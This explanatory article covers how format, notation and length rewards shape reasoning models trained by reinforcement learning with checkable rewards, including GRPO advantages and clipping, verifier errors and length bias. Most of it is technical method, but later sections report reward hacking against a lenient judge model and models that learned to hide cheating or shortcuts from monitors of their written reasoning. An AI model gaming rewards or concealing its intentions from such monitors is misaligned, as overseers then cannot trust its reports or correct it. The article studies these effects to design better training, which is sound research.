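# Side effects of format and structure rewards in reasoning model training

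## How checkable rewards train reasoning models, and where format enters

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train many such models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. The program has to find an answer before it can check it, so developers also ask for the answer in a set format, such as inside a LaTeX box (`\boxed{}`) or between a pair of tags. Training then rewards format along with correctness. Some developers use an explicit format reward, while in other systems format is rewarded only because an answer in the wrong place counts as no answer.

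The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open family of language models. Earlier reinforcement learning for such models had mostly used a reward model, a second neural network that learns from human preferences to score responses. The Tulu team replaced it with a verification function that gave a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which applied this method directly to a base model, a model fresh from pretraining. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Much of the later open work copies some part of DeepSeek's method, including its treatment of format.

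### One training step

A training step begins with a question and a template, the fixed text that surrounds the question. DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero describes an assistant that reasons between "think" tags and then answers between "answer" tags. Base models often need a template because pretraining teaches them to continue text, and they may continue a bare question with more questions. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions without a template, and R1-Zero's base model was the least likely to answer them.

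The model then produces several complete responses, called rollouts, to the same question. It writes each one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At every point it computes a probability for each possible next token, given the question and everything written so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the rollouts differ. DeepSeek generated 16 rollouts for each question and used 32 questions per training step, for a total of 512 rollouts per step.

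Next, an answer extractor searches each rollout for the final answer, using a method that varies between projects. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the Tulu team took the last number in the response. *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's account of its first reasoning models, describes a stricter procedure. The extractor takes the contents of the last box, and a verifier uses algebra software to compare them with the key, so that different ways of writing the same expression pass. For programming problems, the verifier runs the model's code against tests. Each rollout gets a numerical reward, and the last part of the step uses these rewards to update the model.

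### From rewards to an update

The usual algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor needed another network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO takes the average of the group instead. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

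$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A positive advantage makes a rollout's tokens more likely in the same context, and a negative one makes them less likely. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the reward. If a response has a positive advantage because it ended in a box, the update makes the box more likely, along with the algebra before it and any incidental phrasing.

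Suppose the model writes eight rollouts, two of which contain a box, and the program gives a reward of 1 for a box and 0 otherwise, whatever the answer. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The two boxed rollouts each get an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and the other six each get $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$, so boxes become more common. When seven of eight rollouts have a box, each of the seven gets only +0.38, while the one without gets −2.65. Once all eight have a box, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the format reward has no further effect, though the model keeps what it has already learned. If the program also rewards correctness, the format reward is now a constant that cancels out of the formula, leaving only the differences in correctness.

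The division by the standard deviation has a less obvious effect. The documentation of verl, an open training library, describes a GSM8K reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a response with only the format right, and 0 when the format is wrong. A tenth of a point looks like a gentle nudge. But take a question so hard that all eight rollouts are wrong, and let two of them have the right format. The mean is 0.025, the standard deviation is 0.0433, and the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. Whenever format is the only thing that varies within a group, its nominal weight drops out and the small bonus pushes as hard as a full point would. (This follows from the standard formula. Mistral's variant subtracts the group mean but scales by the spread of a whole minibatch, so there a small bonus stays small next to groups with correct answers.)

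GRPO does not apply the advantages without limit. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability that the model being updated gives to token $t$ of rollout $i$, divided by the probability it had when the rollout was written. Leaving aside a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which several later recipes drop, each token contributes the term

$$L_{i,t} = \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

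to the objective that the algorithm maximizes. GRPO averages these terms over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group and over the questions. The first of these averages divides by the length of the rollout, a divisor that Liu and colleagues blame for part of the growth in response length. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. When the advantage is positive, raising a token's probability increases the objective until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$, and after that there is nothing further to gain. When it is negative, the same holds for lowering the probability past $1-\varepsilon$. The device comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, who tried it on simulated robots and got their best results with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Without any limit, training on one of the robots ended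 up worse than a random policy.

Clipping restricts rare tokens more than common ones. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 can gain from rising only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a nominal ceiling of 1.08, which no probability can reach. A form that the base model already uses often can therefore become dominant quickly, while one it almost never uses has to grow in small steps. The DAPO and Magistral recipes both raise the upper limit slightly for this reason, and DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, which removes almost all restriction. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that clipping makes outputs more deterministic even when rewards are random.

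### When there is nothing to compare

Advantages are also zero when no rollout earns any reward. Liu and colleagues point out that if a base model cannot produce a single response with the right answer, reinforcement learning has no signal for improving it. To see whether a model is ready for training, they measure pass@8, the share of problems it solves at least once in eight attempts.

The general measure is pass@k. Its best-known special case, pass@1, is ordinary accuracy: the share of problems solved in a single attempt. Simply drawing $k$ responses and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw a larger number $n$ per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

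$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ responses picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With two correct responses out of eight, a problem contributes 0.25 to pass@1 but 0.79 to pass@4. OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem, and 70.2% when it had 100 samples per problem and only one had to be correct. A rise in pass@1 may therefore mean only that the model now reliably solves problems it used to solve sometimes. With text answers, both measures also depend on the extractor, because a solution it cannot parse counts as a failure.

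A format reward can be stuck at zero for more trivial reasons. In Open R1, an open project to reproduce DeepSeek's results, Qwen and Llama models satisfied the format reward almost immediately, but DeepSeek's own small models never did. In *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models*, lewtun attributes this to the chat template, which already contained the opening think tag, so the tag was missing from the text that the reward function checked. The software also removed the reasoning from that text. The models therefore could not earn the reward, even though they were reasoning as intended.

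### Three ways to reward a form

Format enters most visibly as an explicit bonus. The pattern began with R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with two equally weighted rewards, one for an accurate answer and one for putting the reasoning between think tags. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) uses a recent version, which gives one point for a correct answer and another for a response that has a marked reasoning part and puts its answer after four hash marks. It also requires at least 100 characters of reasoning, to stop the model from writing almost nothing before the answer.

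A gate is stricter because a response must pass it before correctness counts. In Mistral's recipe, a response to a math problem must open with a think tag, contain exactly one pair of such tags, and put its final answer in a box. If the response fails any of these requirements, the reward is 0 and grading stops. A response that passes gets 0.1, and a correct answer adds 0.9.

Format can also enter through the parseability check, which need not look like a format reward. The developer rewards only correct answers, but the extractor looks for them in only one place. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) states explicitly that the answer must go between answer tags and that a response gets 0 if it breaks the format or the answer is wrong. More often, the rule is found in the code. For example, the Oumi library includes a GSM8K reward adapted from verl. The reward's strict mode returns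 no answer when the four hash marks are missing, and a programmer's comment beside that line reads "this also tests the formatting of the model".

The three differ most in how they treat a correct answer in the wrong form. For the bonus, the table assumes the verifier can still read such an answer.

| Response | Explicit bonus of one point | Gate, as in *Magistral* | Parseability check |
|---|---|---|---|
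| Correct, required form | 2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Correct, other form | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, required form | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong, other form | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a parseability check, a correct but unboxed answer gets the same reward as a wrong one. If five of the eight rollouts reach the right answer but only two of those put it in a box, the rewards are the same as before, two ones and six zeros. The three correct, unboxed solutions get an advantage of −0.58, as do the three wrong ones, so the update makes their correct reasoning less likely as well as the omission of the box. The gate is even harsher, because it gives a boxed wrong answer a higher reward than an unboxed right one.

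Such misses are easy to find in real outputs. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) shows a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ending its response to a physics question with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." An extractor that reads only boxes marks this wrong. After RLVR, the model gives the same letter in a box, and the extractor marks it right. Lyu was scoring finished models, but an extractor with the same rule would assign rewards the same way during training.

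One system can combine several of these pressures. The R1-Zero recipe lists only one format reward, for the think tags, but its accuracy reward also required mathematical answers in a specified form, such as a box. Training without an explicit format reward still requires a program to extract the answer before judging it. This is true of *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which rewards only correctness on the ground that format rewards "can hinder exploration".

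### Why developers want it

The first reason to require a format is automatic grading. DeepSeek asked for boxed answers so that rules could check them reliably, since training produced 512 responses per step over 10,400 steps, too many to grade by hand. Without a fixed format, a program that accepts any number near the end of a response will sometimes accept the wrong one. The DAPO team even rewrote its problems. Where the answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new question asked for $a+b+c$, so that the verifier only had to compare whole numbers.

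Tags also separate the reasoning from the answer. DeepSeek justified the tags as an aid to interpretability and later analysis, and the layout has become standard. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states that most existing reasoning models write a long tagged trace followed by a short conclusion.

When other software has to act on a model's output, correct format is close to a functional requirement, because a program can run a search or call a tool only if it can tell where the request begins and ends. *GlobalRAG* (2025) describes a system that answers questions by planning and retrieving documents over several steps, and calls its format reward a "front-door constraint" that keeps those steps machine-readable. Yan and colleagues have their model reason in rounds, each starting from a summary of the last, and stop a rollout if the format is invalid. They first teach the format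 by fine-tuning on examples, then use reinforcement learning to teach the model when to summarize and what to keep.

These are good reasons, but none of them implies that the reward teaches only the form it specifies. The update acts on whole responses, so it can also reinforce whatever tends to accompany a well-placed answer in a particular model's rollouts, such as shorter or longer working, dependence on the template's wording, or perhaps better reasoning. A higher score may reflect such a change, or only the new position of the answer. The recipes above include very large models, but most of the experiments that try to separate these effects use open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, many of them from the Qwen family. Effects found in those models may be weaker or absent in others.

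## Training runs that reward tags, structure and parseable answers

Relaxing a format reward can show which behaviors depend on it. In *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained the same models under two format rules, one that required written reasoning before the answer and one that made it optional. They report that in every run with the optional rule, the models ended up omitting the reasoning block and starting with the answer.

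### A choice between two forms

The strict rule rewards a response only if it puts reasoning between think tags and then gives a boxed answer between answer tags. The looser rule also accepts several such pairs in a row, or an answer block on its own. Under the looser rule, a response in any accepted form gets 3 points, and any other response loses 4. Correctness is scored separately, with 3 points added for a correct boxed answer and 5 subtracted for a wrong or unreadable one. Since the looser rule gives the same format reward with or without reasoning, Sanyal and colleagues expected the models to reason at length on hard problems and skip the reasoning on easy ones.

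The experiments used six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on arithmetic, programming, logic and planning problems. They compared three algorithms: DAPO, REINFORCE++ with a single response per question, and a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. To save memory, training updated only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model.

In one run, the change happened about 600 steps into training, when the outputs moved sharply away from those of the original model, the reward jumped and the responses became much shorter. This suggests the models did not simply fall back on an old habit. The change also depended on the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With a coefficient of 0.1, the model learned the shorter form, while with 0.3 it stayed closer to its starting point and received a lower reward. Recipes that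 drop this penalty remove one constraint on such a change.

Qwen-2.5 7B reached 92.4% accuracy on GSM8K after strict training and 85.5% with the free choice, a lead of 6.9 points for strict training. The table gives this lead for every model and task, calculated from the accuracies Sanyal and colleagues report. A negative value means the free choice did better.

| Model | GSM8K (arithmetic) | rStar-Coder (programming) | ReClor (logic) | Planning-Mystery (planning) |
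|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.7 | +2.3 | +3.8 | +2.4 |
| Yi 6B | +1.3 | +4.6 | +3.3 | +3.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | +6.9 | −0.4 | +6.3 | +3.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | +3.3 | +4.9 | +5.6 | +4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | +4.7 | +1.4 | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | +8.2 | +3.8 | +4.3 | +4.7 |

The strict rule gave higher accuracy in 21 of the 24 comparisons, with an average lead of 3.6 points across all 24. Sanyal and colleagues describe this result inconsistently. In the text, they write that strict training wins on GSM8K for all models, although Gemma-3 4B did slightly better with the free choice. In the caption to their accuracy table, they call the results mixed, with no consistent winner. The results fall between these two descriptions. The three exceptions are all under one point, and without repeated runs it is unclear whether they are more than noise.

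The sample outputs suggest that lost reasoning may not fully explain the lost accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues print three problems that Qwen-2.5 7B answered after each kind of training. The strictly trained model solved all three, and the model trained under the looser rule solved none. In two of its failures, the second model still worked through the problem, but inside the answer tags, where the looser rule accepts any text. In the third, it gave only a number, 10 instead of 13. The think block disappeared in every run. The shorter responses suggest that a good deal of reasoning went with it, but we cannot tell how much from the tags alone.

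The comparison also changed the prompt along with the reward rule. The prompt for the strict rule told the model that it first needed to think, while the prompt for the looser rule said that it could choose to think if it was "not comfortable answering the question". The second wording presents a direct answer as the normal case and thinking as an option when the model is in doubt, although Sanyal and colleagues regard it as neutral. Some of the difference may therefore come from the prompt. Training with the looser reward and the strict prompt would have separated the effects of the reward and the prompt.

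### Why the shorter form wins

Sanyal and colleagues attribute the result to a built-in preference for simplicity in this kind of training. The reward values allow a simpler explanation. A response with a think block has more tags to get right, so it can break the format rule in more ways. On GSM8K, strict training gave Qwen-2.5 7B a lead of 6.9 percentage points. A correct answer earns 8 points more than a wrong one, so that lead is worth about $0.069 \times 8 \approx 0.55$ points per response. A valid format earns 7 points more than an invalid one, so the accuracy advantage disappears if responses with a think block break the format 8 percentage points more often than responses without one.

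This calculation is only an illustration, because the accuracies come from finished models and the error rates during training may have been quite different. But the jump in reward at step 600 is consistent with the calculation. Both forms receive the same reward when they are valid, and Sanyal and colleagues state that the jump did not come from more correct answers, so the most likely source is a drop in format errors. Once the model has stopped writing think blocks, no group of rollouts contains one, so the update has no examples showing that reasoning would now earn a higher reward.

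A controlled experiment on faulty rewards provides similar evidence. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes how Egashira and colleagues rigged an arithmetic checker so that a particular feature of the response would let a wrong answer pass. The damage depended on the extra reward the feature brought, multiplied by how often the model used it before training. When the feature was the word "python", pass@1 fell to 0.6%, versus 85.6% under a sound checker. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A feature that worked only half the time did not spread. These results can be explained without a special preference for simplicity, since a form spreads if it earns more reward than the alternatives and the model already produces it occasionally.

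### Nested formats and larger rewards

In a second experiment, Sanyal and colleagues rewarded three increasingly difficult requirements, each of which included the one before it: a box anywhere in the response, a box inside answer tags, and the full layout, with a think block followed by a boxed answer in its own tags. Meeting each requirement added the same reward, so a response in the full layout received all three. The models learned to use the box within 200 to 300 steps and only then made progress on the answer tags.

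Sanyal and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the models learned the full layout. In the introduction, they write that it "was never learned", but in the caption to the learning curves and the detailed description of them, they write that the models mastered it last. The description of the curves is more specific and probably right. If so, the experiment weakens the general claim, because it shows that models learn to use the think block when doing so earns extra reward.

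Part of the order also follows from the design, because the three formats are nested. Every response in the full layout has a box inside answer tags, so the success rate for the full layout cannot exceed the rate for the answer tags, which in turn cannot exceed the rate for the box. The three curves could still have risen together, so the finding is the delay between them.

Larger rewards for the harder forms shortened the sequence. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, a response in the full layout earned 7 points and a response with only a box earned 1. The models still learned the box first and made little progress on anything else for 150 to 200 steps. Then the success rates for the answer tags and the full layout rose almost together, so the models largely skipped the middle form. The models in these runs learned the full layout after the box, although Sanyal and colleagues say in their abstract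 that a fourfold reward could not prevent the collapse to bare answers. That collapse occurred when the two forms were alternatives, whereas these runs used nested rewards.

The last experiment made the three forms mutually exclusive and gave them equal rewards. All the models settled on the easiest form and never explored the other two. The easiest form requires only that the response end with a box, so a response can contain pages of reasoning and still qualify. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the models preferred less thinking. As printed, the pattern for the hardest form also allows no space or line break between the closing think tag and the opening answer tag, although the strict rule in the first experiment did. A single line break there would have lost the model the entire reward. Because the rewards were equal, a model that already earned the full amount could not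 increase it by changing its form.

It is unclear whether the nested and exclusive runs included a reward for correctness. Sanyal and colleagues state in the appendix that all their experiments combine correctness and format rewards, but define the total reward for these runs using format rewards alone. Without a correctness reward, the runs would show only the order in which a model learns punctuation, not its willingness to reason. The free-choice runs do not have this problem because their total includes both rewards.

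The amount of evidence is also uncertain. A typical run took about 7.5 hours on one GPU, and the whole study took about 200 GPU-hours, enough for about 27 typical runs. But the accuracy comparison alone covers 48 separately trained models, two for each entry in the table above. Some runs may have been much shorter than others, but the claim that the collapse occurred in every run across models, tasks and algorithms needs independent replication.

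### Rules that are too strict

Developers who train models for their own use have also reported problems with format rules, usually in less detail. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten open base models and found that strictly requiring boxed answers hampered exploration, especially in models that followed instructions poorly. This is to be expected, since a parseability check treats correct but unboxed solutions as failures.

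A rule can also be too strict about what comes after the answer. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, trained three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and tried a format reward that was zero if more than 70 characters followed the final box. They wanted to stop the models from producing gibberish after answering, but the rule could make training collapse early, with a sharp fall in accuracy. They give no figures for this effect. Another flaw is that a model that solves a problem and then adds two sentences to check its result gets the same format score as a model that never writes a box.

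The limit on trailing text may not be the whole explanation. In the exclusive experiment described above, the easiest form allowed nothing after the box, and the models learned it every time. However, Sanyal and colleagues tracked the format rewards in those runs, and a model can satisfy a format rule while its mathematics gets worse.

Lu and colleagues had more success when they simply counted tags. For a layout with four tags, they gave a quarter of a point for each tag that appeared exactly once. They did not check the order of the tags, which the models got right anyway. Partial credit provides a training signal before the model has learned to produce the complete format. It also prevents a nearly perfect response with one misplaced character from scoring the same as an empty one.

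The same study shows that removing format rewards can also do harm. Lu and colleagues' main method mixes several templates in one training run, each with its own format reward. When they kept the templates but rewarded only correct answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model largely ignored the requested layouts, and training collapsed after about 1,500 steps. With the format rewards, the model kept improving for more than 2,000 steps. This result is specific to training with mixed templates, where the format rewards maintain the variety that the method depends on.

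### Keeping format below correctness

A common remedy is to make the format bonus smaller than the reward for a correct answer. Kazakov and Javat (2026) did this in *Structure Over Scale* when they trained 8-billion-parameter base models. A correct answer earned 1 point, and formatting earned at most 0.75, split equally between closing the think block and writing something after it. They set this limit so that training would favor correctness over compliance with the template.

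Their penalties partly undo this protection. Missing or unclosed tags reduce the reward by 0.3 points, so a correct solution without the tags earns $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$, less than the 0.75 for a wrong answer in perfect form. This assumes that the program finds no closed block and awards neither half of the bonus. To guarantee that correct answers always score higher than wrong ones, the reward for correctness must exceed the full difference in score between the best and worst form, including penalties. Here the bonus and the tag penalty alone add up to 1.05, more than the 1 point for correctness, and there are further penalties for faults such as repetition and empty think blocks.

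A sufficient margin ensures that a badly formatted correct answer earns more than a well-formatted wrong one, but it does not stop a model from adopting a form that is easier to produce and makes its answers a little less accurate. In the free-choice runs of Sanyal and colleagues, 8 points were at stake for correctness and 7 for format, and the think block still disappeared. Under standard GRPO, the margin also has no effect in groups with no correct answer, because dividing by the standard deviation scales up whatever reward difference remains. Kazakov and Javat switched this scaling off, so the bonus kept its intended size in their runs.

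Multiplying rewards protects against rewarding wrong answers better than adding them does. Yan and colleagues train a model that reasons in rounds and summarizes its progress after each. They multiply the correctness reward by a factor that favors fewer rounds, so a wrong answer earns zero however efficiently the model reached it. They use no format reward during reinforcement learning, even though their software relies on format to pass summaries from one round to the next. If the software finds no valid summary, the rollout ends and the verifier grades the last output. A model that garbles a summary halfway through a problem will usually have no answer yet, so the correctness reward already penalizes the error.

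This arrangement pushes the model toward a particular form only where the task depends on it, and the content of the summaries seems to improve. Before reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.5% on the 2024 AIME with its own summaries and 32.4% when another model wrote them. Training on correctness alone taught the model to write summaries that suited how it continued from them. It then scored 50.9% with its own summaries, and replacing them lowered the score to 48.4%.

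The method works because the model learns the format during fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning starts. Yan and colleagues argue that without this preparation, the model would rarely write a usable summary and so would receive too little reward to learn from. Teaching the format earlier also means that it does not compete with correctness for reward.

Similar trade-offs appear when developers reward other properties of the text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero often mixed languages in its reasoning, so when DeepSeek trained R1, it added a language-consistency reward based on the share of words in the intended language. The company reported that this slightly reduced performance, but accepted the loss for readability. Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models on writing constraints that a program can check, such as a required keyword or number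 of paragraphs. The models got better at meeting the constraints but tended to put them ahead of the request itself. Adding a reward for general response quality reduced the problem.

### Correct answers in the wrong notation

A reward can favor a format unintentionally. Suppose the answer to a question is 1/2, and the verifier compares strings, so it marks 0.5 wrong. The model writes eight correct rollouts, four with the fraction and four with the decimal. A sound verifier would give all eight the same reward, and the question would add nothing to the update. The faulty verifier gives the fractions a 1 and the decimals a 0, which produces advantages of +1 and −1. These advantages are as large as they would be if four answers were actually wrong, so the update pushes the model strongly toward fractions on a question it can already solve. As the model learns to write fractions, its measured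 accuracy on the question rises from 50% to 100%, although its mathematical ability hasn't changed.

Verifiers often reject correct answers. Huang and colleagues (2025), whose results Gupta and Joshi summarize, found that when rule-based verifiers accepted a mathematical answer, it was correct at least 99% of the time. But the verifiers recognized only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions. In another audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were exactly equivalent to the key. An examination of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, most often with differences in language, formatting or notation.

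Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, in which the verifier rejects correct answers regardless of how the model writes them, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the response. The distinction matters for training because a model can learn to avoid only the systematic errors. It can do so by adopting the notation that the verifier accepts, and the rejections then act as a format reward that the training recipe doesn't specify.

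A faulty verifier can teach the model notation only if the rollouts for a question differ in notation. If the model writes all eight answers as decimals, the verifier rejects them all and the model learns nothing from the question. This may happen often. One of the surveyed studies found that verifier errors tend to occur together within a group of rollouts, although questions that are hard for the whole group may account for some of this. In a study by Xu and colleagues, the model scored 51.8 after training with the verifier's natural errors and 54.5 after training with the wrongful rejections corrected.

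When string matching rejects correct answers because of their notation, a more tolerant verifier is often a good solution. The DAPO team avoided the problem by rewriting questions so that every answer was a whole number. Using a language model as the judge is riskier, because it can accept responses for their form alone. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge tended to approve responses that began like reasoning. After training against this judge, the model answered with only the words "Thought Process:" in 94% of cases.

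### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

The experiments so far concern layout and notation, but a reward can also act on the content of the reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They penalized a model when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

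Google introduced a similar penalty by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Both penalties concerned what the model wrote about its conduct, not tags, boxes or other formatting.

In Google's run, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Monitoring the reasoning for such remarks would therefore have overstated any real decline in shortcuts. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

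## Why responses grow longer: analysis of the loss and experiments with length rewards

A model's responses can grow longer without its reasoning improving. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout training, and Liu and colleagues traced part of this growth to the way GRPO averages its loss, which can lengthen some responses even if the extra text contributes nothing. Many researchers had taken the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect and check its work.

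### Why long wrong answers get off lightly

GRPO divides by response length, so it discourages a long wrong answer much less than a short one with the same advantage. If two wrong answers to the same question each have an advantage of −1, every token of a 100-token answer gets a penalty of 1/100 = 0.01, while every token of a 1,000-token answer gets 1/1,000 = 0.001. Among correct answers, the update favors brevity. With an advantage of +1, the 100-token answer gets +0.01 per token and the 1,000-token answer gets +0.001.

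The penalty per token matters even though both wrong answers get the same total penalty. Standard policy-gradient training, from which PPO and GRPO derive, applies the full advantage to every token. Until clipping takes effect, dividing a response's loss by its length is equivalent to dividing its advantage by that length.

Suppose a model can write only four responses to a question, each equally likely: two correct ones of 300 tokens each, and two wrong ones of 100 and 1,000 tokens. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Without division by length, a small update makes both wrong answers less likely, and the expected length falls because the wrong answers are longer on average. Dividing each advantage by the response's length gives scores of +0.0033, +0.0033, −0.010 and −0.001, with an average of −0.0011. Responses with above-average scores become more likely, so the 1,000-token wrong answer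 gains a little probability, and the expected length rises.

A response counts as "wrong" here whenever its reward is below its group's average, so a long correct solution that fails a parseability check also gets a smaller penalty per token.

Liu and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation, which also inflates small format bonuses, introduces a second bias. When four of eight rollouts are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles each reward's distance from the mean. When one or seven are correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples the distance. The division therefore gives very hard and very easy questions more relative weight than their rewards alone would.

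### Removing the divisors

Liu and colleagues propose a correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), that drops both divisions. The advantage is the reward minus the group mean, and the code divides every response's summed token loss by the same constant, such as the maximum response length. With a constant of 3,000, each token in either of the two wrong answers would get a penalty of 1/3,000.

They compared the two losses on the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, using R1-Zero's template, questions from the MATH dataset and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Responses grew with the reward under both losses, so the bias does not explain all the growth. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers, with similar accuracy. Responses also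 lengthened less with Dr. GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining. Because the correction removes both divisors at once, neither experiment isolates the effect of the length divisor.

Liu and colleagues also audited five open implementations of PPO, GRPO's predecessor: trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. The PPO objective, as they write it, sums the token terms without dividing by response length, but all five implementations divided by it. They suspect that the habit came from pretraining, where software packs text into fixed-length contexts, so taking the mean only divides by a constant. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero had both reported that responses grew longer with PPO. Because both used the length divisor, those reports are not evidence that responses grow without it.

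Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, later compared GRPO's averaging with DAPO's, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group. With GRPO's averaging, training was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and left wrong answers much longer than correct ones. Training was stable on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Nohara and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the lengths of responses to the same question varied at the start of training. The standard deviation of these lengths was 1.10 times the mean for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.45 times the mean for the DeepSeek model, so dividing by length produced far more unequal weights for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

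Nohara and colleagues also tried to replicate a published method for shortening outputs, which samples 16 responses and trains only on the 8 shortest. Instead, the responses grew longer than in ordinary training. They suggest that by discarding long responses, the method also discarded the long wrong answers that training would otherwise have penalized.

Measurements from single training runs are weaker evidence. *APO* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, reports that wrong responses were longer than correct ones throughout GRPO training and that the gap widened. But as a model improves, its remaining mistakes increasingly come from hard questions, which tend to get long answers anyway. *R²PO* (2026) reports, based on only 100 test problems, that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens while correct ones stayed at 212.

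### Disagreement about the size of the effect

*Cliff* (2026) argues that GRPO lengthens responses only when the correct ones in a group are longer than the wrong ones, so a model cannot gain by padding. This rule comes from summing the advantages of all the tokens in a group without dividing by length. The rule can fail when the division is included. In the four-response example, the expected length rises even though the correct answers are shorter on average than the wrong ones.

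*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias is minor in GRPO because correct and wrong responses contribute about equally to each update. It describes a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that computes one probability ratio for the whole response. In GSPO, correct responses dominate the updates and the bias makes outputs shorter.

Other influences on response length can outweigh the divisor. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO reduced responses to almost nothing. The study's own reward, which includes a length penalty, kept their length stable, but responses grew out of control without the penalty. Diagnosing the bias therefore requires comparing losses with everything else held fixed, not just observing a change in length during GRPO training.

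### What current recipes divide by

Developers still disagree about the right divisor. *ARLArena* (2026) distinguishes four ways of combining the token terms. Two of them sum the terms within each response and differ only in scaling. The table shows how the main options treat the two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens.

| Method | Example | Weight per token, short to long | Weight of whole response, short to long |
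|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each response, then across responses | GRPO | 10 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| Average over all tokens together | DAPO | 1 : 1 | 1 : 10 |
| Sum within each response, divided by a constant | Dr. GRPO | 1 : 1 | 1 : 10 |

No method equalizes both columns, which explains some of the conflicting advice. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to answer some questions briefly and others at length. It averages over all tokens because GRPO's method would weaken learning from the long answers, which the model needs for the hardest problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, instead advises switching to GRPO's averaging if responses lengthen while accuracy stays flat, so that long and short answers count equally. They would count equally as whole responses, but the long wrong answer would again get a tenth of the penalty per token. The guide also says Dr. GRPO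 was designed to solve this problem, although Dr. GRPO removes the averaging that the guide recommends.

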